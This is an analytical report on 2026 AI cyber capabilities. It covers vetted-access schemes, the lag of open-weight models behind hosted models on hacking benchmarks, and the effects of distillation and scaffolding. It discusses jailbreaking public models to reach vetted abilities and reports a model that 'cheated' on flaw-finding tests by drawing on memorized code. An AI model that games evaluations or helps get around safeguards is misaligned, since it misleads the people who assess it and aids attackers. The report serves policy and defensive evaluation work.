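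The two tiers differ greatly on offensive work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the company's models answered advanced requests, such as ones about combining several exploits or getting around a login. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5% with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which needs Red, answered 95.0%, up from 57.3% for its predecessor. Blue removes the filters around the model, so the small increase with Blue suggests that nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's refusals on this test came from its training. Blue is meant for tasks like code review and incident response, which this test doesn't measure.

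The same tests suggest that Red mostly reduces refusals rather than adding skill. GPT-5.6-Cyber was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at turning known flaws into exploits, but worse at finding flaws and writing them up. On a harder exploit test, GPT-5.6 Sol did better under the standard limit on the number of steps. Much of the skill that OpenAI reserves for vetted users is therefore already in a model that anyone can use, behind refusal training and classifiers. This may be less true of GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* presents as a major leap in skill. Vetting lets a provider keep strict safeguards for everyone else without shutting out professionals, but it can't make up for safeguards that are easy to break.

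### How Anthropic and Z.ai choose their partners

Anthropic began with a much shorter list of about 50 organizations. These first Glasswing partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to Fortune (2026). In June, Anthropic added about 150 more from over 15 countries and from industries such as power, water and healthcare. 9to5Mac (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that Samsung and NATO were among the members.

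Anthropic chooses Glasswing partners mainly because a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). For most partners, it estimates that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New partners must also meet Anthropic's security requirements. OpenAI mainly assesses whether the person or company applying can be trusted with the model. Under Anthropic's criterion, a trustworthy researcher who maintains no important software would have little basis for joining.

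This is a sensible way to choose the first 200 organizations, since each one protects so many people, but this approach can't serve everyone who needs help. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced cyber tools. If the number were only 200,000, the June list would cover one in a thousand.

The split between Fable 5 and Mythos 5 followed later that month. The two share one underlying model, so the split is a rule about who gets access. Anthropic kept the split for the next versions, according to *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1* by Liu, who applied for vetted access to them. The public now gets a strong model for ordinary work, which it did not when Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview altogether. But anyone who gets past Fable 5's safeguards reaches some of the ability that Anthropic vets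 people for, whereas Mythos Preview had no public version to jailbreak. Anthropic thinks someone will probably find a universal jailbreak eventually, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

Anthropic also runs a Cyber Verification Program, which any paying customer can apply to join. It originally offered one level of access to the less powerful Opus and Sonnet models. Since October 6 it has had three tiers and has included Mythos, starting with Mythos 5.1, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. The two companies' approaches have become more alike, because Anthropic has added an application process to its original closed list and OpenAI, which began with open applications, now keeps its strongest model for a small group.

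Z.ai's scheme was much shorter. Axios reported that its partners used GLM-5.3 in controlled environments during a planned two-week delay before the company published the weights. OpenAI and Anthropic can withdraw a partner's access at any time, but Z.ai could no longer do so once the weights were public.

### Stolen accounts and dishonest insiders

An attacker who can't pass the checks might take over a vetted user's account. The physical key is a strong defense against a stolen password, and OpenAI adds a 48-hour wait when someone recovers an account with a saved recovery key. The list of approved network addresses for GPT-6 Cyber makes a stolen access key less useful elsewhere. None of these measures helps if the attacker already controls the defender's computer, though gaining that control usually takes some skilled hacking.

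Anthropic may have had a failure of this general kind. According to a VKTR headline, an unauthorized group reportedly gained access to the company's "most dangerous" AI days after its launch. If so, limiting access to a short list of reputable partners was not enough to keep outsiders out. But a headline is weak evidence, and this one doesn't show whether the group stole an account, had help from an insider or got in some other way.

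A dishonest employee is harder to stop, because their identity, security job and account are all genuine. OpenAI lets employers decide which of their staff get access, so the quality of the vetting varies by employer. The risk also grows with the number of users. If one vetted user in 10,000 were willing to misuse the model (an invented rate), a scheme with 1,000 users would probably include no such user, while one with 300,000 would include about 30. Admitting the hundreds of thousands of defenders Anthropic has in mind would make the scheme fairer but misuse more likely.

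A vetted user is easier to hold to account than an anonymous one, because an insider has a job to lose and the provider can trace suspicious requests to a known customer. This deterrent is weaker against someone who expects the misuse to go unnoticed among a professional's normal requests. The provider has also deliberately reduced the filtering that would have stopped some of that misuse.

OpenAI also says it trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the scope that researchers set. This should reduce accidental testing of systems without permission, but it doesn't stop a user from lying about which systems they have permission to test.

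### Third-party platforms and zero-retention contracts

Many companies use models through a cloud service or another company's product, and some have zero-retention contracts, under which the provider doesn't store their requests. These arrangements limit how well the provider can monitor use. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.4-Cyber, it warned that it might restrict such customers because it would know less about the user, the environment and the purpose of a request.

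OpenAI and Anthropic now admit some customers who use their models through other companies' clouds. Amazon's cloud service offers GPT-5.6 Cyber to eligible customers, according to AWS's *Daybreak Red*, but OpenAI still has to approve each one. Anthropic requires customers of Microsoft's cloud to link their accounts to its verification portal before they apply. The developers therefore still decide who gets access, but they learn little from an initial identity check about what people do afterwards.

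An early Anthropic application form, *Cyber Use Case*, excluded organizations with zero-retention contracts. Anthropic later let them join through a separate workspace where it does keep data. OpenAI requires zero-retention customers to set up what it calls Private Safety Processing before they use GPT-6 Cyber. Defenders have good reasons to keep a list of their own unfixed flaws away from any outside company, but a provider that keeps no records can't investigate misuse later. A separate workspace is a fair compromise for routine testing, but it helps less when an organization wants the model for its most sensitive work.

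OpenAI's partner program lets many organizations benefit from the model without being vetted themselves. Ordinary Daybreak users may not use the model on behalf of customers, but approved partners such as Accenture, IBM and CrowdStrike can use it to test and repair their clients' systems. According to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), the partner keeps control of the model and agrees with the client on what the partner may test. OpenAI relies on the partner to make sure that the client owns the systems.

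### Small defenders and foreign researchers

O'Shei argues that vetting protects companies that can afford expensive compliance contracts, but leaves the independent maintainers of the open-source software those companies depend on exposed to automated bug-finding by others. OpenAI says a purchase doesn't guarantee access, and individuals can apply for Blue. But money still matters, and so does belonging to an organization, since only organizations can apply for Red.

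OpenAI's *Daybreak* addresses the cost of access by offering $1 billion in subsidies over six months to groups including local governments, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. The subsidies make an approved tier cheaper to use but no easier to get. This may be enough for maintainers, who mostly need to find and fix flaws in their own code, which Blue covers. Independent penetration testers have more reason to complain, because their job includes attacks that Blue still blocks.

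Developers can also give small defenders the results of a model's scans without giving them the model. OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits have done this for 65 open-source projects, where experts check the findings and maintainers decide which fixes to accept. Anthropic's Claude Security product now scans customers' code with Mythos 5, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access to More Defenders*, and Z.ai offers to scan maintainers' public code with a GLM model. Scanning services avoid most of the vetting problem when the developer or a trusted partner runs the model and sends the findings to the people responsible for the code. They can't replace a flexible tool during a break-in, when defenders need to ask questions nobody planned for.

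Foreign defenders can also be denied access because of their location or nationality, however trustworthy they are. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. The US order of June 12 barred every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including people living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls for checking users' nationality. A company that knew its users' nationality could obey such an order without cutting off everyone else. But better checks would also make it easier for a government to exclude foreigners, and a foreign hospital or power company that relies on an American model could suddenly lose it through no fault of its own.

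### Private companies as gatekeepers

Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, told reporters in April that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*. OpenAI wanted objective criteria and automated checks instead of case-by-case decisions, and the article contrasted this with Anthropic's more restrictive approach.

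OpenAI has found this hard to live up to. Checking someone's identity is fairly objective, but one of OpenAI's current criteria is whether they can "strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which is a matter of judgment. OpenAI's decisions about access also affect competition, because a security company with GPT-6 Cyber can offer its clients something that a rival without it can't.

As long as the strongest models stay restricted, however, someone has to decide who gets access. A developer knows its model well, can act quickly, and will suffer some of the damage if it admits the wrong people. Handing the choice to a government would not guarantee better decisions. When the government cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic complained that the order gave no specific details of the concern behind it, and argued that the power to block a model should come with a transparent, fair and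 clear process based on technical facts.

The same standard is reasonable for companies that turn defenders away. OpenAI doesn't meet it when it refuses an applicant and won't discuss the checks behind the decision. It has a plausible reason to keep the details of those checks private, because a full explanation would teach impostors how to pass, but an independent reviewer could still see them and hear an appeal.

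## How soon open-weight models match the hosted ones

Vetting and filtering keep an ability from attackers only while they can't get it elsewhere. The second step of the replication argument is that they already can, because models with comparable ability are available without safeguards. Several organizations tested this in 2026. Most estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best hosted ones at hacking, but the gap depends heavily on the kind of hacking.

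### How to measure a capability lag

A tester fixes a set of tasks and scores both kinds of model on them. The tester then finds the earliest hosted model that did at least as well as the open-weight one, and subtracts the release dates:

- capability lag = release date of the open-weight model − release date of the earliest hosted model with an equal or better score

GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026. If the first hosted model to reach its score was Claude Opus 4.6, from February, the lag is four months.

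This calculation shows how long ago hosted models first reached the level of today's best open-weight models. It can't show how long the newest hosted models will keep their lead, because no open-weight model matches them yet.

A lag of a given number of months also means a larger gap in ability when models are improving faster. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by Lyptus Research, which rated models by the length of the hacking tasks they could handle, measured in the time a human would need. That length had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Open-weight models trailed the best hosted models by about 5.7 months, so they could handle tasks roughly half as long. If progress were twice as fast, the same lag would limit them to tasks roughly a quarter as long.

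### AISI's study of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro

The most detailed public measurement is the one AISI published in July 2026. It gave the models 70 narrow tasks, each testing a specific skill such as attacking a website or working out what a compiled program does. The tasks came in four levels:

- 18 for people with a technical background but little security experience, such as data analysts
- 25 for apprentices with one to three years in security
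- 19 for practitioners with three to ten years
- 8 for experts with more than ten years

Each model had five attempts per task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) on each attempt. At all four levels, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, two hosted models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

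AISI also ran the models on "The Last Ones", its 32-step network attack involving about 20 machines. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. Overall it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that had not been among the best at hacking.

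AISI summed this up as a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it had measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The new range fits GLM-5.2 well but understates DeepSeek V4-Pro's lag on the long attack, which was more than seven months. The evidence that the gap is narrowing is fairly weak, since the two ranges overlap and the new one is based on only two open-weight models.

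AISI gave the network result less weight because it has only a few such simulations. It couldn't tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because the model lacked a hacking skill or because it couldn't keep a long plan going. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so it probably understated their abilities slightly. It warned that its figures didn't predict whether open-weight models would reproduce the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

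The open-weight models were much cheaper. On tasks that both models in a pair always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, so an attacker who uses another hosting company or buys hardware may pay more or less.

A cheaper model can partly make up for lower skill because the same budget buys more attempts. One task with Opus 4.5 costs as much as 44 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. If a cheap model had a 5% chance (an invented figure) of solving a harder task on each try at that price, 44 tries would produce at least one success about 90% of the time. Retrying doesn't help with a step the model can't do at all, though, and on a real network the failures may alert the defenders.

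### CAISI's assessments and the case of Kimi K3

CAISI also put GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6, using a method that comes from the scoring of school exams. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is:

- p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimates all the θs and δs together from the results of many models on four cyber benchmarks. It then rescales them so that 400 points correspond to a tenfold difference in the odds of success. A model that is 400 points weaker than one with an even chance at some task would solve it about one time in 11. The method allows comparisons between models that took partly different tests, but it reduces hacking to a single number. The separate scores show how much that hides:

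| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |

ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages, and scores how far it gets toward a complete exploit. CTF-Archive is a set of hard hacking puzzles. Mythos Preview led on ExploitBench and GPT-5.5 led on CTF-Archive, so even among hosted models, which one is best depends on the test.

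CAISI turned off the hosted models' outer filters to measure what the models could do, but ordinary users get them with the filters on. The gap between what GLM-5.2 and a hosted model will do for a criminal is therefore smaller than the gap in the table.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it did better than GLM-5.2 but built no complete exploit for any of the 41 flaws, while the most capable models built complete exploits for about 20 on average. Kimi K3's overall ExploitBench score was 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

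On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 also completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, so its lag behind the hosted models can reasonably be calculated in two ways. Its average is close to the 16 steps of Opus 4.6, which puts it five months behind. This is the better guide to what an attacker could count on. The lag is only about three months if measured from April, when Mythos Preview became the first hosted model to complete the attack, and that figure is the better guide to what a defender might face.

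### How close GLM-5.3 came to Mythos Preview

GLM-5.3, released in August, is the strongest open-weight model at hacking in these tests, and estimates of its lag vary more. CAISI put it about four months behind the leading American systems, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Lee and Barry (2026), of the research group Epoch AI, estimate a longer lag for the same model in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*. Epoch AI's cyber index combines about fifteen benchmarks, mostly about building exploits.

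GLM-5.3 looked closest to Mythos Preview in Anthropic's test. Fasano and colleagues found that GLM-5.3 built a working exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench (12%), compared with 56 (14%) for Mythos Preview. A difference of six could easily be due to chance. On this evidence, an open-weight model took about four months to match one that Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release.

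ExploitBench results from other testers show a clearer gap. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* reports that when the benchmark came out, Mythos Preview reached the highest level on 21 of the 41 flaws and averaged 9.90 points out of 16. Japan's AI Safety Institute later tested GLM-5.3, which reached that level on 8 flaws and averaged 8.34 points, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The averages are close because ExploitBench gives marks for partial progress, but an attacker needs the complete exploit, and Mythos Preview managed that more than twice as often. The test conditions weren't identical, and Mythos Preview had occasional human hints, though without them its average fell only to 9.55.

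All these results overstate what either model could do to a real browser. The Japanese institute pointed out that ExploitBench runs V8 by itself, without Chrome's other protections, and that the models may have seen the 41 flaws during training.

The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on longer operations, in which the model had to choose its own route through a simulated network and recover from failures. It completed 3 of 13 scenarios at least once. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed 9 of 10 in a separate assessment with somewhat different tests. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Irregular had seen the same progression in hosted models, starting with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. If GLM-5.3 is still near the start of that progression, it lags hosted models by around eight months on long attacks, though the comparison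 is loose.

The main published estimates are:

| Tester | Open-weight model | Tasks | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | 70 narrow tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Long network attacks | almost 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Four cyber benchmarks | 4 months |
| CAISI, reported by AsiaOne | GLM-5.3 | Cyber tasks | about 4 months |
| Lee and Barry | GLM-5.3 | About fifteen cyber benchmarks | 6–7 months |
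| Lyptus Research, reported by The Decoder | Several | 291 tasks of varying length | 5.7 months |

### Why the estimates differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tasks. Z.ai's own figures, which Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters, compare GLM-5.3 with Mythos 5, which came out in June. On a test of finding and confirming flaws in code, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and Mythos 5 scored 83.8%, so GLM-5.3 caught up about two months after Mythos 5's release. But on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. In a timed test of building attacks, GLM-5.3 completed 105 tasks in two hours and Mythos 5 completed 181. In four more hours, GLM-5.3 completed another 25 and Mythos 5 another 66, which widened the gap.

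KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that Z.ai openly describes the model as better at finding flaws than at exploiting them deeply. Z.ai has little reason to invent a result that makes its own model look worse. GLM-5.3's high score for finding flaws deserves more caution. When Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs, GLM-5.3 drew on code it had memorized in about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Hosted models do this too, so it may not change the lag between open-weight and hosted models, but it makes such tests a weaker measure of how well any model would find flaws in unfamiliar software.

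Long operations are harder to match because errors accumulate. Suppose, again with invented rates, that one model gets each step right 98% of the time and another 94% of the time, and neither can retry. They are hard to tell apart on a single step, but over 32 steps the first finishes 52% of its attempts and the second 14%. Real models can often retry, which reduces the effect.

The lag formula can also mislead when a hosted model makes a sudden jump. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on Epoch's index, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*. In the benchmark's first results, GPT-5.5, from the same month, reached full code execution, the highest level, on only 2 of the 41 flaws, and the other hosted models in that comparison reached it on none. The earliest hosted model to do at least as well as GLM-5.3 was therefore Mythos Preview, which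 gives a lag of four months, even though GLM-5.3 scored far below it. If a tester instead estimates when the trend reached GLM-5.3's level, the same scores can give a different lag.

An open-weight model's lag also depends on when it is measured, and it is shortest on the day the model comes out. If GLM-5.3 was four months behind in August, anyone relying on it in October was using abilities that hosted models had reached six months earlier.

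Testers also differ in how much effort they put into drawing out a model's ability. In the Japanese institute's first test, GLM-5.3 averaged only 0.61 points out of 16, below GLM-5.2. The model had submitted nothing for grading on 32 of the 41 tasks. Once the institute corrected its scaffolding, the same model scored 8.34. The institute also retested GLM-5.2 but kept its earlier result of 5.22 for Opus 4.8, so the comparison between GLM-5.3 and Opus 4.8 may favor GLM-5.3.

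Lyptus Research found a similar effect in a hosted model, GPT-5.3-Codex, which could handle tasks of 3.1 hours with a budget of two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. At a doubling time of 5.7 months, that gain equals about ten months of progress, more than the whole lag between open-weight and hosted models. An attacker who can spend weeks tuning an open-weight model may therefore get more from it than any of these tests did. This is why a low score is much weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability than a high score is that it has one.

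However, *How far behind are open models?* compares public tests with private ones and finds that the public ones understate the general gap by almost a factor of two. It also warns that testers who rent open-weight models from a low-quality hosting company may make the models look worse than they are.

General tests are a poor substitute for a hacking test. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 open-weight models have trailed hosted ones by an average of four months in general ability, less than Lee and Barry's figure for hacking. But CAISI found GLM-5.2 six months behind in general ability and four in hacking. This matters for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of Kimi K3 whose weights Moonshot promised to release by November 4. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports a score of 65.7% on a test of coding agents, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 58.2% and just behind Claude Opus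 5.5 at 66.4%. Kimi K3 was much weaker at hacking than its general scores suggested, and Moonshot reduced K3.1 Pro's hacking ability, which may have widened that difference. The coding score therefore can't establish how far Kimi K3.1 Pro trails the hosted models at hacking.

### Distillation as a shortcut

In distillation, a developer gives a stronger model many tasks, collects its answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This saves much of the trial and error that went into the stronger model, so it could shorten the lag. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competitors.

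Axios reported in June that researchers at the security company Graphistry had suggested Z.ai distilled GLM-5.2 from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, and that Z.ai did not comment. In September, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique during talks in July, according to Reuters's *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

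People also disagree about how good a distilled model can be. A White House memorandum of April 23 said that such models "do not replicate the full performance of the original" and only appear comparable on selected benchmarks. If so, benchmarks would understate the real lag. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this had been true a few months earlier but was no longer always true, citing GLM-5.1's hacking ability as an example.

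The results for GLM-5.3 suggest that distillation is one factor among several, at least for hacking. In the Japanese test, it built complete or nearly complete exploits for 8 flaws, while Opus 4.8 did so for 1. Even allowing for the uneven test conditions, Z.ai is unlikely to have got that skill just by copying Opus 4.8. Mythos Preview would have been a better model to copy, but few outsiders could use it. Distillation may still have supplied much of the general coding ability that Z.ai built on.

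The value of safeguards on hosted models depends partly on how much of the catch-up comes from copying those models. If copying explains most of it, vetted access and filters against bulk copying stop individual attackers and also delay the open-weight models those attackers would switch to. If copying explains little, the lag depends mostly on the other developers' own research and computing power, which safeguards on a hosted model can't affect.

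### Which abilities are already available without safeguards

The second premise of the replication argument is right about abilities that hosted models have had for six months or more. The hacker in Uren's account carried out those break-ins with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. By June 2026, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.5 on AISI's long network attack and GPT-5.2 in general ability, so an attacker could do much of that work with a model that no provider can withdraw. For narrower tasks the wait may be shorter. By Z.ai's figures, GLM-5.3 matched Mythos 5 at finding flaws after only about two months. Lee (2026) found in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3 turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users got the update, at roughly $1,000 each.

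The premise fails for the newest abilities, which have tended to involve the longest and most demanding operations. In the summer of 2026, the newest ability was reliably taking over a whole network. Kimi K3 did this on "The Last Ones" in 1 of 10 attempts, while the best hosted models succeeded in 6 or 7. In the autumn, it was finishing most of Irregular's scenarios, which GPT-6 Astra did and GLM-5.3 did not. Reliability matters a great deal to an attacker who may get only one attempt before the defenders notice.

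What counts as "comparable ability" therefore depends on the date. In December 2026 it means roughly what hosted models could do in the spring or early summer. If the lag stays the same, open-weight models that can do much of what only hosted models can do now will be free to download by the middle of 2027. Until then, safeguards on the newest hosted models can still keep some help from attackers, but safeguards on older ones keep very little from anyone able to run a large open-weight model.

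## How much scaffolding and fine-tuning add

These lag estimates all depend on the scaffolding and computing budget that the tester gave the model. The Japanese test of GLM-5.3 showed that changing the scaffolding alone can greatly change a score. An attacker can also change the scaffolding, spend more on computing, or train the model further. These changes would shorten the lag only if they helped open-weight models more than hosted ones.

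### What a test score measures

A language model by itself only produces text, so its scaffolding has to carry out its commands and let it retry after a failure. A score is therefore a joint result:

- score = f(model, scaffolding, computing budget, task)

Published comparisons often name the model but not the scaffold. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) notes that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on a programming test in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Anthropic's own. Researchers often present a gain of two to four points as a meaningful advance, so readers can mistake a change of scaffold for a new generation of model.

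Scaffolding can also hide differences between models. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that models tied when the scaffold performed every critical step, but differed once they had to do the work themselves. Two models with equal scores may therefore perform very differently on a target that the scaffold's designer didn't anticipate.

Computing budget matters too, especially in long attacks. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models on "The Last Ones" and on a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Performance rose with the logarithm of the budget and showed no plateau. For a model that can use T tokens, this means roughly:

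- performance = a + b × log₁₀(T)

Here *a* sets the model's starting level and *b* is how much it gains each time the token budget grows tenfold. Going from 1 million to 10 million tokens adds as much as going from 10 million to 100 million, but takes a tenth as many extra tokens.

### Holding the model fixed

*Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (2026) is one of the few papers to compare scaffolds directly on hacking tasks. It reports tests of one model, alias2-mini, on 33 challenges from Cybench, a set of professional hacking puzzles. The best scaffold solved 15. Four scaffolds between them solved 17, and a system in which different scaffolds exchanged findings solved 19. This is a modest gain on a small test, and running several scaffolds probably takes more computing power than running one.

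A larger study of programming found that scaffolding had even less effect. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), three open-weight models, including GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, attempted 642 tasks in each of three scaffolds. The choice of scaffold explained 0.3% of the variation in whether a run succeeded, the choice of model 2.7%, and the task 32%. Scaffolding had more effect on token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another, though GLM-5.3's token use hardly changed.

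These results fit the Japanese institute's experience if a bad scaffold greatly lowers a model's performance but competent ones work about equally well. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of the field, supports this reading, finding that a minimal scaffold with well-chosen tools can get nearly as much from a model as a complex one.

Attackers can change more than the scaffold. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of changing the number and length of attempts, the instructions, the software and the training of one open-weight model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder. The unmodified system solved 58% of exercises from a hacking competition for high school students in a single attempt. With eight hours on one high-end chip, costing less than $36, the researchers raised that rate by more than 40%, to above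 81%.

Wei and colleagues argue that hacking is unusually easy to improve in this way because an attacker can usually tell whether an attack has worked. But the largest gains came where the model could start over after a failure. An attacker can do that with a downloaded copy of a program, but repeated failures on a live network may lock an account or alert the defenders. The exercises were also easy and the model is now old, so the study is better evidence that a model's hacking can be improved cheaply than that GLM-5.3 would improve as much.

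*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) worked out from completed Cybench runs how each would have ended with less money to spend. Larger budgets brought more successes, but the benefit varied widely between models.

### Whether the gap narrows

Some evidence suggests that scaffolding mainly helps weaker models. In the survey's figures for programming, GPT-4o scored between 23.2% and 38.8% depending on the scaffold, while the much stronger Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 scored between 73.2% and 77.6%. Strong models have less room to improve, but this doesn't fully explain the difference, because the best scaffold doubled GPT-4o's odds of solving a task compared with the worst and raised the Opus models' odds by only about a quarter. However, the results came from different sources, and the Opus range mixes two models.

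This pattern may arise because scaffolding can supply planning that a weak model lacks and a strong one can do for itself. *Cochise* (2026) notes that researchers who automate penetration testing have replaced complex scaffolds with simpler ones as models improved, while earlier studies found that extra structure helps smaller models on attacks across several machines. PentesterLab (2026) reports that the makers of Winfunc, a bug-finding system, are removing scaffolding because current models can do more of the reasoning themselves.

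The most striking evidence that scaffolding narrows the gap between smaller and larger models comes from general tasks rather than hacking. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), strong models built scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini, which averaged 48.8% without one. With the best scaffold, it beat the larger GPT-5.4, which had no scaffold, on all four tests. This shows that scaffolding can make up for a difference in model size, but not that the difference would disappear if both models had the same help.

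Bigger token budgets seem to favor newer models. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) examines AISI's results for ten models on 71 hacking exercises, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. All ten were still improving at 50 million tokens. Across the benchmarks in the study, newer models usually reached higher scores at large budgets, mainly because they could solve harder tasks and did so more consistently. On "The Last Ones", Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving well before the end of the attack, apparently because it had reached the limit of its ability.

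Z.ai's model card for *GLM-5.3* shows how the answer can depend on the way one measures the gap. It covers more models on ExploitGym, the timed test in which extra hours widened Mythos 5's lead over GLM-5.3. Out of 869 exploit-building tasks, the models completed:

| Model | Two hours | Six hours | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 29 | 39 | 10 (34%) |
| Kimi K3 | 36 | 70 | 34 (94%) |
| GLM-5.3 | 105 | 130 | 25 (24%) |
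| GPT-5.6 Sol | 216 | 293 | 77 (36%) |

GPT-5.6 Sol, the only hosted model in the table, gained the most attacks, so its lead over each of the other models grew, but Kimi K3 gained far more in percentage terms. The number of attacks matters more to defenders because they have to defend against each one separately. Z.ai describes its test conditions only for the open-weight models, so the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is less certain.

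Some models are too weak to use a given scaffold. In APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026), security engineer Niels Provos describes a bug-finding workflow he built around GLM-5.1. A smaller distilled model that might have run on an ordinary workstation couldn't operate the workflow, so Provos had to run GLM-5.1 on Z.ai's hardware. Leading models can also fall short. In a passage quoted by ndurner, the internet company Cloudflare describes running several of them in a single scaffold. It says that models other than Mythos Preview would identify an interesting flaw and then stop without building a complete attack.

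Scaffolding therefore probably narrows the gap on short, well-structured tasks, while larger budgets widen it on long ones. A proper test would need four scores, for a weak and a strong model each with and without the additions:

- change in gap = (strong with − weak with) − (strong without − weak without)

A negative result would mean that scaffolding and fine-tuning narrow the gap between the two models. Each model would need scaffolding suited to it, and the tasks would have to be hard enough that the strong model couldn't solve them all. Running the comparison at equal cost as well as equal tokens would also help, since open-weight models are often much cheaper and an attacker's limit is usually money.

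### Finding a flaw and recognizing one

In the boldest claim for scaffolding, which concerns Mythos Preview, Fort argues in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that the advantage in AI security lies in "the system, not the model". Fort is the founder and chief scientist of Aisle, whose business is such a system, so this conclusion suits the company commercially.

Aisle took flaws that Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos Preview and gave the relevant code to eight small, cheap models, most of them open-weight. All eight identified the flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was harder. One open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, identified the core of it, while another classified the code as robust.

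But Aisle had already selected the faulty function for the small models and often included hints, whereas Mythos Preview had started with whole programs. Fort acknowledges this and calls the small models' results an upper bound on what they would achieve in a fully autonomous search. Fort reasonably argues that a good scaffold would select the function, but Aisle didn't test whether a scaffold running on these models could.

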